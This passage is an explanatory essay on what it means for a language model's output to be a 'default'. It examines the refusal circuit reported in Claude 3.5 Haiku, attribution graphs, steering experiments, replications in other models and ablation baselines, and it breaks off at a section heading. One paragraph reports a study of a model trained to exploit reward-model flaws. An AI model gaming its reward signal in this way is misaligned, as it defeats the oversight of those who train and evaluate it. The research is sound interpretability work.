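# What makes an output a neural network's default: ablation baselines, bias terms and resting states

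## Transformers, features and the idea of a default

A default is what happens unless something intervenes. Researchers who study the internals of large language models use the word this way for some model behaviors, most prominently refusing to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They concluded that its "can't answer" features are active by default in any exchange with a user, and that the model answers only when recognition of a familiar name or topic suppresses them. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reported this as a finding about Claude's "default state".

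The word "state" is hard to apply to a language model, which has nothing like the position a door on a spring returns to when nobody pushes it. The model computes only when it is given an input. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as the repeated application of one function M to a growing text. At each step, M is applied to the text so far, S, and its output M(S) is appended to S to form the next input. Internal values exist only within one application. Working models do keep intermediate results in a key-value cache, but they could recompute everything in it from the text. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that an operator could pause the process between two words for any length of time without changing the output, whereas a person's brain stays electrically active during sleep.

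So the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default has to mean that it refuses relative to some point of comparison, which a researcher has to choose. It cannot mean that the model is in a refusing state while idle.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each new token, the text passes through the layers once, in a fixed order, in what is called the forward pass. The pass begins with a table that assigns every token a vector, called its embedding. From then on, the model keeps a running sum at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. The added information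 stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Most layers have two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head at position i adds

a₁x₁W + a₂x₂W + … + aᵢxᵢW

to the stream, where the x's are the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, W is a learned matrix and the a's are attention weights that the head computes from the text. The weights are never negative and always sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing.

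The other part is the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works within one position. It computes

MLP(x) = g(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where g is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. Each number that comes out of g is the activation of one neuron. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are bias terms, learned constants that the layer adds whatever the input is. They look like an obvious place to search for a network's default, but many models do without them. Ferrando and colleagues name Llama, PaLM and OLMo; *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds Gemma, and cites evidence that the omission makes training more stable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) notes that newer models such as LLaMA-4 and Qwen3 use a form of normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) that often lacks a bias term too. How much the omission matters is less clear, because the line between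 a bias and an ordinary weight is partly a matter of bookkeeping. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one can rewrite any model with biases as a model without them, by adding a dimension to the stream whose value is always one.

After the last layer, a final matrix U turns the sum at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum as well (leaving normalisation aside):

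logits = (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs)U

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to every logit changes no probability, so a logit of zero is not inherently neutral.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. The embedding goes straight to the final matrix, and the best the model can do is predict the next token from the present one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Its output still depends on a particular token, so removing all the layers does not expose an output that belongs to the network alone.

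### Features and transcoders

Individual neurons are awkward units for explanation, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the MLP layers in terms that a person can read. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the basic version, the transcoder. It takes the input x of an MLP layer, computes a long list of numbers f of which only a few differ from zero, and rebuilds the layer's output from them:

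f = ReLU(xE + c), output ≈ fD + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards a close match to the real output and penalises having many nonzero entries in f at once. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and a feature tends to be active for one recognisable concept, such as a sport or a first name. The constants c and d are bias terms that belong to the transcoder, so a researcher who uses it to study a model without bias terms may reintroduce some.

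Transcoders have two main designs. A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder also learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLP layers, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

With the transcoder, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt add to or subtract from later features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which holds the attention weights fixed at the values the original model computed for that prompt and adds error terms wherever the transcoder's imitation falls short. Features then affect one another linearly. The edge from a source feature to a target feature has the value a × w, where a is the source's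 activation and w is the connecting weight. A source with activation 2 and weight −1.5 contributes −3, and a negative contribution like this is what "inhibits" means in such a graph. The value a × w is also the difference between the target's actual input and the input it would have if the source were at zero. The graph therefore already uses zero as the reference value, though nobody has argued for that choice in the particular case.

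Using zero as the baseline has another consequence, which Ameisen and colleagues list among their method's limitations. The graphs contain only active features, so they omit any feature that something else has suppressed. To find such features, they compare pairs of prompts and look for features that are active in one and could have been active in the other. A claim that a feature is on unless suppressed therefore starts with a choice of which prompts to compare.

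Researchers disagree about how far features are the model's own units. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the next token matched the original model's on half of the prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared 13 openly available transcoders with the MLP layers they imitate, in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers, a large share of the feature activity (from 58% in the smallest Gemma model to 83% in the largest) came from features that closely match a single neuron. The other features varied more between training runs and agreed poorly with how the real layer responds to small changes in its input. This does not overturn Lindsey and colleagues' results, because the comparison did not include the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder and they checked their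 graphs by intervening on the original model. It does mean that "this feature is active by default" is first of all a statement about a trained dictionary, and that extending it to the model requires evidence from the model itself.

### Systems that settle

Some networks do have resting states in the full sense. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, a single state that the system approaches and stays in. The textbook example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which units keep updating one another. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) describes how its activity moves quickly from a random start to the nearest attractor and returns there after a small push. An observer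 can find such a resting state by letting the network run undisturbed, but a Hopfield network usually has several attractors, and the starting point determines which one it reaches.

An ordinary transformer's forward pass ends after the last layer, whether or not the activations have stopped changing. Each layer also has its own weights, so there is no single update rule that could have a fixed point.

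Looped language models are a partial exception, because they send the text through the same block of layers many times and the internal values may then converge. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on 256 mathematical word problems and measured the distance between the values after each loop and those after the 128th. The distance shrank rapidly in three models (Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama), but in the fourth, Ouro, the values kept drifting. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for convergence. If each loop shrinks differences between nearby states by at least a constant factor, and the starting point is close enough to the fixed point, the distance to that point falls geometrically. According to the paper, a trained transformer block need not satisfy this condition.

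These models might seem to supply the missing resting state. But their fixed points depend on the prompt. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, write the settled state as a solution of

z⋆ = F(z⋆; x)

where F is the shared block and x is the input, which Huginn, the model they build on, feeds in again at every loop. Change x and the solution changes. A simplified version, which Blayney and colleagues use to explain stability, makes the dependence explicit. If one drops the non-linear part of the update, each loop replaces the state h with Ah + Be, where e is the embedded input and A and B are matrices. Provided that every eigenvalue of A is smaller than one in size, repeated loops lead to

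h⋆ = (I − A)⁻¹Be

which is the input multiplied by a fixed matrix. In the converted Llama the largest eigenvalue was 0.48 in size, well inside the limit. Blayney and colleagues also tested untrained 12-layer models, and every version that did not receive the input again at each loop was unstable. What a looped model settles into is its response to a prompt, held steady. That is a long way from the position of the door when nobody is pushing.

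### Five meanings of "default"

No resting state fixes the meaning of "default" for neural networks, so writers have used the word, or could use it, to mean several different things.

"Default" may refer to the most frequent output across a population of prompts, which anyone can measure by counting outputs, without examining the network's internals. In this sense, an assistant that answers most of what people ask has answering as its default.

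A default may refer to the output that a network produces in a given context unless something opposes it. The precise counterpart in logic is a default rule, which permits a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it (Antoniou, *Knowledge Engineering Review*, 1998). The standard example is the presumption of innocence, under which an accused person is taken to be innocent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Courts may follow that rule and still convict most of the people they try, so a default in this sense can be rare in practice. The claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this sense and applies to prompts formatted as a conversation, since the same model guesses a sport for an unknown person when the prompt lacks that formatting.

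A third meaning of "default" is the output a network produces after a researcher removes a component. The later layers still receive some value in place of the component's activation, so this default depends on the value the researcher chooses.

A network's default can also mean the output produced by its bias terms and whatever else stays the same for every input. This definition requires a rule for dividing a computation into a constant part and a part due to the input.

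A network's default can also mean the output it approaches as its input becomes uninformative, for instance as noise gradually covers a picture. Different ways of making the input uninformative may lead to different outputs.

### A toy refusal circuit

An artificial example with one input and two constants is enough to compare these meanings. Let K equal 1 if a model recognises the name in a question and 0 if it does not, and let the model compute a refusal score

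r = 3 − 5K

The model refuses if r is above 0 and answers otherwise. For a recognised name, K = 1 and r = 3 − 5 = −2, so it answers. For an unknown name, K = 0 and r = 3, so it refuses.

The numbers are invented, but the example follows the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues propose, in which a push towards refusal is present in every conversation and a recognition signal outweighs it for known names. In an attribution graph, the edge from recognition to refusal would have the value −5 for the known name. It would be missing for the unknown name because the recognition signal is zero.

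The formula does not determine how often K equals 1. If nine out of ten questions concern famous people, answering is the model's most frequent output, even though the model refuses unless recognition opposes the refusal.

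## The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The evidence for the toy circuit comes largely from one question asked about two names. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it replied "Basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name they had invented, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

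The attribution graph for the first word of the apology, "I", contains two competing pathways. One runs from features related to sports to features that promote naming a sport. The other promotes the apology and is stronger on this prompt. At its centre is a group of features labelled "can't answer", which are also active in other texts where the assistant corrects a user's premise or says it lacks information. Some of this group's input comes from features that are active on practically any text formatted as a chat between a human and an assistant. Some also comes from an "unknown name" group, which receives input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature for first names in general.

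On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" group was at 10% of its Batkin level and the "unknown name" group at 4%. The graph shows negative edges to these groups from features specific to Michael Jordan and from a third group, "known answer". The features in this third group are active when a user asks about people or things the model probably knows. They were also active for Batkin, at 28% of their Jordan level, so recognition in the real model is a matter of degree, unlike K in the toy circuit.

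The researchers assembled these groups by hand and chose the labels. The "unknown name" label depends on the graph itself. Lindsey and colleagues report that the features in this group are active quite consistently on last names, and that their place in the circuit suggested they represent unfamiliarity.

### What an edge shows

The value of an edge is a × w, and Ameisen and colleagues define the weight w as a sum over all the linear routes from source to target, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with their weights held fixed. Activations are never negative, so a negative edge always means a negative w. All the edges that arrive at a feature add up to its total input,

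h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

and the feature is active if h exceeds a learned threshold.

The equation has no constant term, so the input that keeps a "can't answer" feature active must come from the prompt's tokens, other active features or the error terms.

Some invented numbers show why suppressed features are hard to find. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1. On the Batkin prompt, it receives 4 from the chat-format features and 2 from "unknown name", for a total of 6, so it is active. On the Jordan prompt, it still receives 4 from the chat-format features, but it receives nothing from "unknown name" and −5 from "known answer". The total is −1, so the feature is inactive. A graph that shows only active features omits this feature and its inputs of 4 and −5, which are needed to show that it was suppressed.

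Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand if they already suspect it matters. Lindsey and colleagues found their candidates by comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts and focusing on features active on at least one of them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a wider search for features that a single ablation would switch on. They also note that studying weights across many prompts does not solve the problem. Many of those weights are accidental and have no effect in practice, and an obvious way to discard them is to keep only pairs of features that are active together. But this filter would also discard the strongest cases of inhibition, because a feature that reliably silences another is never active at the same time as it.

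An edge describes a direct effect on one prompt. It does not show whether the source feature also changes where attention heads look, because the method freezes attention. It also describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. To measure the difference, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts in their small 18-layer model and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream.

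### Steering in both directions

Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the circuit by changing feature activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. A factor of −10 sets a feature to minus ten times its original activation, and positive factors raise the activation. The table gives the probabilities of the model's first token.

| Prompt | Group changed, and factor | Most likely openings |
|---|---|---|
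| Batkin | none | "I", the start of a refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "can't answer", −10 | chess (39%) |
| Batkin | "unknown name", −20 | chess (88%) |
| Batkin | "known answer", +5 | chess (51%), tennis (14%), refusal (9%) |
| Jordan | none | basketball (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "can't answer", +20 | refusal (54%), basketball (34%), "None" (11%) |
| Jordan | "known answer", −20 | words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
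| Jordan | "unknown name", +20 | basketball (99%) |

Most of this fits the proposed circuit. Suppressing the "can't answer" features makes the model name a sport for Batkin, who does not exist. The pathway that promotes naming a sport was already active on this prompt, but the refusal pathway outweighed it. One could therefore call guessing the default for this prompt too, relative to an intervention that removes the "can't answer" features.

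Two results on the Jordan prompt fit less well. Pushing down "known answer" should have produced the ordinary apology, but the model instead gave odd one-word answers that suggest uncertainty. Raising "unknown name" had no effect, and Lindsey and colleagues report that stronger steering broke the model before any refusal appeared. The "can't answer" group stayed at 8%, about the same as without the intervention, so the extra activity in "unknown name" did not raise it. Perhaps the negative input from the Jordan features was too strong to overcome, or "unknown name" may have less influence on "can't answer" than the Batkin graph suggests. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

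The negative steering factors also limit what these experiments show. A feature with activation a and weight w to some target normally contributes a × w. Steering by a factor M makes the contribution M × a × w, a change of (M − 1) × a × w. Switching the feature off (M = 0) removes its contribution once, while a factor of −10 produces a change eleven times as large and −20 a change twenty-one times as large. Transcoder features never have negative activations on real text, so no prompt would produce these conditions through those features. The experiments are good evidence of the direction in which a feature pushes, but much weaker evidence that its ordinary activity decides between answering and refusing.

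Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, and that the feature must then be multiplied by a negative number. They suspect that the features play the expected roles but that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues likewise conclude from the high intervention strengths that their features and connections are only part of the mechanism.

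Some of the agreement between graph and experiment also comes from the method itself. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when attention is frozen, steering a feature is almost certain to change its direct targets as the graph predicts, because the effect and the prediction depend on the same linear weights. A drop in "can't answer" after steering "known answer" is therefore only weak confirmation on its own. The change in the model's output is more informative because it depends on all the computation that follows.

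### Papers by Karpathy and Batson

Lindsey and colleagues used the same circuit to explain a mistake that the model makes without any steering. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it apologised and said it could not name a paper with confidence.

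For Batson, none of the "known answer" features was active. Steering them by a factor of 5 led the model to describe Batson as a researcher with several papers, but it still declined to give a title. At a factor of 15, activity in the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups fell to zero, and the model credited Batson with an invented work called "The Batson Principle".

For Karpathy, several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It still said Karpathy had written many influential papers and asked which field the user had in mind, so the intervention had not removed its information about him.

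The proposed explanation is that the name's familiarity suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the particular fact. If this is right, the signal that suppresses "can't answer" depends on whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer the question. The toy circuit behaves the same way, because K depends on the name alone.

### What the words "by default" rest on

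The claim that refusal is the default depends on the positive edges from chat-format features to "can't answer" in the Batkin graph. Since the chat-format features are active in nearly every conversation, Lindsey and colleagues infer that "can't answer" is also active unless something suppresses it.

This inference goes somewhat beyond what the graph shows. The part of an edge that runs straight along the residual stream has the same weight on every prompt, but the part that passes through attention heads varies with what the heads attend to. On the Batkin prompt, "unknown name" also added to the effect of the chat format. To find out whether the format alone is enough to take the "can't answer" features over their thresholds when nobody has mentioned a name, one would need to measure those features across a large and varied set of conversations.

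Even if the inference is correct, the default it describes is itself the effect of an excitation. Something has to switch the "can't answer" features on, and that something is a property of the input. The toy circuit hides this by using a constant. A more faithful version would be

r = 3A − 5K

where A is 1 if the text has the format of a chat and 0 otherwise. For an unknown name in a chat, r = 3 and the model refuses. For the same name in ordinary text, r = 0 and it does not. The 3 looks like a fixed property of the network only as long as every prompt under consideration is a chat.

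Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the same dependence. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with pickleball. The researchers describe such guessing as in some sense the "natural" behavior, which finetuning (further training on examples of good assistant behavior) then mitigates. The model therefore guesses by default in plain text, where a refusal would need a cause, but in a chat it refuses by default unless it recognizes the name. Lindsey and colleagues allow for this in their general discussion, describing such circuits as active by default "in certain contexts".

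Their study of a different model shows how readily a chat format can come to activate a particular set of features. That model had been trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Features related to those flaws were active in every conversation, even when the topic was unrelated, and received direct input from the chat-format features. The researchers think finetuning most likely created this link.

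The same publication also uses "default" in another sense. In one case study, the model completes the same sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The publication calls English the "default output" because features that represent a meaning in all languages have stronger direct connections to English words, while words in other languages depend more on additional, language-specific features. "Default" here means the output with the shortest route, and evidence for that would not show that the output appears whenever nothing opposes it.

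### "Known" and "unknown" features in Gemma

Some months before the Haiku study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported features for familiar and unfamiliar names in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders but use their sparse features to rebuild the internal values at one point in the model instead of imitating a layer.

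They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature they then computed a separation score,

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

and selected the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest. The same procedure with the signs reversed gave a feature for known names. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men", and the "known" feature on the correct versions.

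So Gemma has a feature for unfamiliarity. The scores don't show whether refusal in Gemma is a default, because two arrangements would produce the same pattern of activity. Unfamiliar names might switch the feature on, in which case refusal would respond to a positive signal of ignorance and would not be a default. Or every name might switch it on and recognition switch it off again. Lindsey and colleagues propose the second arrangement for the "unknown name" group in Claude 3.5 Haiku, based on the graph's edges.

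Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model refused some of them. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction to the residual stream raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the "known" direction lowered them slightly. The added vector was about twice as long as the typical residual stream vector at that point, so this experiment has the same weakness as the factors in the Haiku study. In a further test that avoids this weakness, they altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply.

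Two of their other observations matter for comparisons with Haiku. First, steering with the "unknown" feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, including that of the heads that normally retrieve facts about it. An attribution graph with frozen attention would miss this effect, so Haiku's circuit may have a similar part that no graph has shown. Second, when they asked Gemma 2 2B a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a certain person or film, it leaned towards yes even for unknown names. A single model may therefore lean towards claiming knowledge in one question format and still refuse in another.

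### Tests in other models

Few attempts to repeat these findings have cleanly confirmed them. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests the base version of that model, which was not trained as an assistant. The model did not refuse to answer, so the test could not show a refusal being suppressed. Its top guess for Michael Batkin's sport was golf, at 12.1%. The author then added the 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin to the Batkin prompt at twice their strength. Basketball rose from 3.4% to 12.5% and became the top prediction. At five times their strength, the output became meaningless.

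This result does not replicate the Haiku circuit. Haiku produced "chess" when the researchers raised "known answer", as one would expect if this had lifted a general block on answering. Gemma produced Jordan's own sport, and the thousands of Jordan features presumably include many that represent basketball. The reverse test also failed. Removing the 4,697 features reduced the probability of basketball for Jordan from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features reduced it by about as much.

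A stricter test comes from Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* They took the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B and asked whether values that occur on real prompts are enough to change the model's behavior. In what they call installation, they copy a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one. The result is a fraction,

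ρ = (change in the rate of declining after the copy) / (natural difference between unknown and known names)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model declines 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% about known ones, a difference of 60 percentage points. If copying the value raises the rate for known names from 10% to 16%, then ρ = 6/60 = 0.1, and the feature accounts for a tenth of the effect.

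Che and Li confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that strong steering with the "unknown" feature makes the model decline. But within its natural range, the feature had almost no effect, and installing its value transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. A separately fitted direction for refusing instructions passed the same kind of test, so the method can detect an effect when there is one. They also replaced the single features with a direction computed from the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction's value had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma the pattern was closer to the reverse.

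These results do not refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues steered whole groups of features from a different kind of dictionary, and a group may carry information that a single feature does not. Che and Li also caution that removing one component can leave behavior intact when others carry the same information. But the Haiku study's main causal evidence also comes from steering far outside the natural range, and in Gemma such steering suggested a much larger role for the feature than it has in ordinary use. Running a version of Che and Li's test on Haiku's "can't answer" group would be more informative than further steering at a factor of 20. Che and Li also cite a replication in Qwen by Vicentino (2026), in which steering a single feature did not improve the model's calibration and ablating several features increased hallucination.

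A feature that detects unfamiliar names does not necessarily promote refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated real from made-up entities but lowered the logits of refusal tokens. When the question was about the capital of "Norlandia", the late layers mostly promoted "Nor", copied from the start of the name, and the detection signal pushed the output towards fabrication.

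Models also vary widely in how often they decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on PopQA, a set of factual questions, a Llama model refused 62.9% of the time and a Qwen model 1.7%. If "default" means the most frequent output, the Llama model's default on these questions is to refuse, while the Qwen model's is to answer.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the results that contrast most sharply with the Haiku account. They studied ten instruction-tuned models from five families, using questions that have no definite answer or that lack a necessary passage. For each question, they took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer, subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, and split this margin into contributions from individual attention heads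 and MLP layers. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the result. On average, the margin still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers.

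These results are only loosely comparable with Lindsey and colleagues' proposal that Haiku abstains by default, because an unanswerable question differs from a question about an unfamiliar name. One could say that these models do the opposite, answering by default and abstaining through a late correction, but a component's effect is not the default just because it acts first. Nguyen and colleagues also label components by whether they add more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so a component that pushes towards abstaining on every question, but less strongly on answerable ones, can count as promoting answering.

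## What remains when a component is removed: zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

One way to look for a network's default is to remove a component and see what the model does without it, which researchers call ablation. If Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to answer questions about a person unless recognizing the name suppresses the refusal, then ablating recognition should make it refuse for everyone. But later layers still receive some value in the component's place, so the output after ablation is the network's response to the value the researcher chose.

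### Five replacement values

Let C(x) be a component's value on the input x, such as an attention head's output or a feature's activation. M(x) is the model's ordinary output, and M(x; v) is its output on x when a researcher replaces C(x) with v and lets all later computation run as usual. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) puts the common ablation methods into this form. For a set D of prompts, the methods differ only in the choice of v.

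| Ablation | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x; 0) | What does the model do if the component contributes nothing? |
| Mean | M(x; m), where m is the average of C over D | What does it do if the component contributes its average amount whatever the prompt? |
| Resample | M(x; C(x′)), where x′ is a random prompt from D | What does it do if the component has the value that belongs to some other prompt? |
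| Counterfactual | M(x; C(x*)), where x* is an edited copy of x | What does it do if the component has the value it would have had with one detail of the prompt changed? |
| Optimal | M(x; v*), where v* is the constant with the lowest average loss over D | How well could the rest of the model do without any information from the component? |

The loss in the last row measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the ablated model gives low probability to tokens that had high probability under the original model.

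*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between the first two rows by splitting a head's output into two parts:

C(x) = m + d(x)

Here m is the component's average output over a reference dataset, and d(x) is its deviation from that average on prompt x. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only d(x). Mean ablation therefore preserves anything the component does on every prompt in the dataset.

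Counterfactual ablation needs pairs of prompts that match almost token for token. In one standard task, GPT-2 must complete a sentence such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. The edited prompt changes the first year to 1801, so nearly any ending is valid. Many behaviors have no such pairs. As Li and Janson point out, adding "not" to "Paris is a city" shifts every later token by one position, so the values no longer line up. The edited prompt also shares most of its content with the original, so the replacement still carries some information about x. Li and Janson therefore call counterfactual ablation partial and reserve the term "total ablation" for methods whose replacement value is independent of the input, which covers the other four rows.

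### The toy circuit without recognition

The toy circuit r = 3 − 5K has only one input, so replacing K fixes the output for every prompt. Suppose two versions of D both consist of questions about people, and the model recognises 30% of the names in one and 80% in the other.

| Replacement for K | 30% of names known | 80% of names known |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | r = 3, refuses | r = 3, refuses |
| Mean | r = 1.5, refuses | r = −1, answers |
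| Value from a random prompt | refuses in 70% of runs | refuses in 20% of runs |
| Value from a copy with an unknown name | r = 3, refuses | r = 3, refuses |
| Optimal constant | r = 0.86, refuses | r = −0.92, answers |

The mean of K is the share of known names, so mean ablation gives 3 − 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 when 30% of the names are known and 3 − 5 × 0.8 = −1 when 80% are. The model stops refusing when the share passes 60%. Resampling gives either 3 or −2 on each run, and the model refuses as often as the random prompt contains an unknown name.

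To find the optimal constant, we treat r as the logit for refusing minus the logit for answering, so the probability of a refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). The original circuit then refuses with probability 95% for an unknown name and 12% for a known one. The Kullback–Leibler loss is lowest when the ablated circuit's refusal probability equals the average of these probabilities over D. With 30% known names, the average is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 12%, or about 70%, which corresponds to r = 0.86. Mean ablation gives a refusal probability of 82% on the same prompts, which is too high because the probability is not a linear function of r. If 57% of the names are known, mean ablation gives r = 0.15 and the circuit refuses, while the optimal constant gives r = −0.09 and the circuit answers.

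The circuit is the same in both columns of the table. If we define the default as "what the model does without recognition" and measure it with mean ablation, this model's default is to refuse when we average over a list of obscure names and to answer when we average over a list of celebrities.

### Deleting information and inserting it

Zero ablation gives the same result in both columns, but this isn't a strong reason to use it, because K = 0 already represents an unfamiliar name in this circuit. Setting K to zero on a question about Michael Jordan removes the information that the name is familiar and also falsely indicates that it is unfamiliar. If the circuit stored "unknown" instead of "known", a zero would indicate that the name is familiar.

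Li and Janson separate these two effects. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the component normally passes on. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The replacement may make the model treat x like some other input x′, as in the Jordan example, or it may contradict what the rest of the network has computed about x, so that later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training.

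A classifier with two possible inputs, two labels and one component that tells the inputs apart illustrates the difference between deleting information and spoofing it. If the component's information is deleted, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it has for the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both cases remove the same information, so all the extra loss comes from spoofing.

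Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No other total ablation can do better. When the replacement value is independent of the input, the expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage from another total ablation must then be spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no information about the individual prompt either. The constant is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

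Li and Janson ablated the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object identification task. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. By their accounting, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from the missing information.

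Counterfactual ablation came much closer to optimal ablation, with the optimal loss at 88.9% of the counterfactual loss for the median component. The average losses are further apart (0.0035 for optimal and 0.0296 for counterfactual), so counterfactual ablation must raise the loss far more for a minority of components. The ranking of components also matters, because researchers use ablation to decide which parts to study. Optimal ablation's ranking was the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

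The loss above the minimum may not all be "spoofing". The constant v* is found by searching over the whole dataset, and like the mean it can preserve whatever is common to all the prompts in D, for instance that a name should come next. Li and Janson also acknowledge that an optimised constant may make the model use mechanisms it did not previously use for the task, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks. And if a component always carries strong, exact information, there may be no neutral value to find.

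Researchers often describe the same problem by saying that an ablation takes the model "out of distribution". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the natural activations can form, swapping single coordinates between inputs will produce unnatural combinations if it is done often enough. For example, if two neurons always take values on the unit circle, they can produce (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not on the circle.

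Li and Janson argue that staying in distribution is the wrong standard for internal components. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, so nearly any change to it is unnatural. An unnatural value does no harm if the later layers treat it like the original. But replacing Jordan's value with Batkin's can mislead, even though Batkin's value is natural.

### Findings that depended on the replacement

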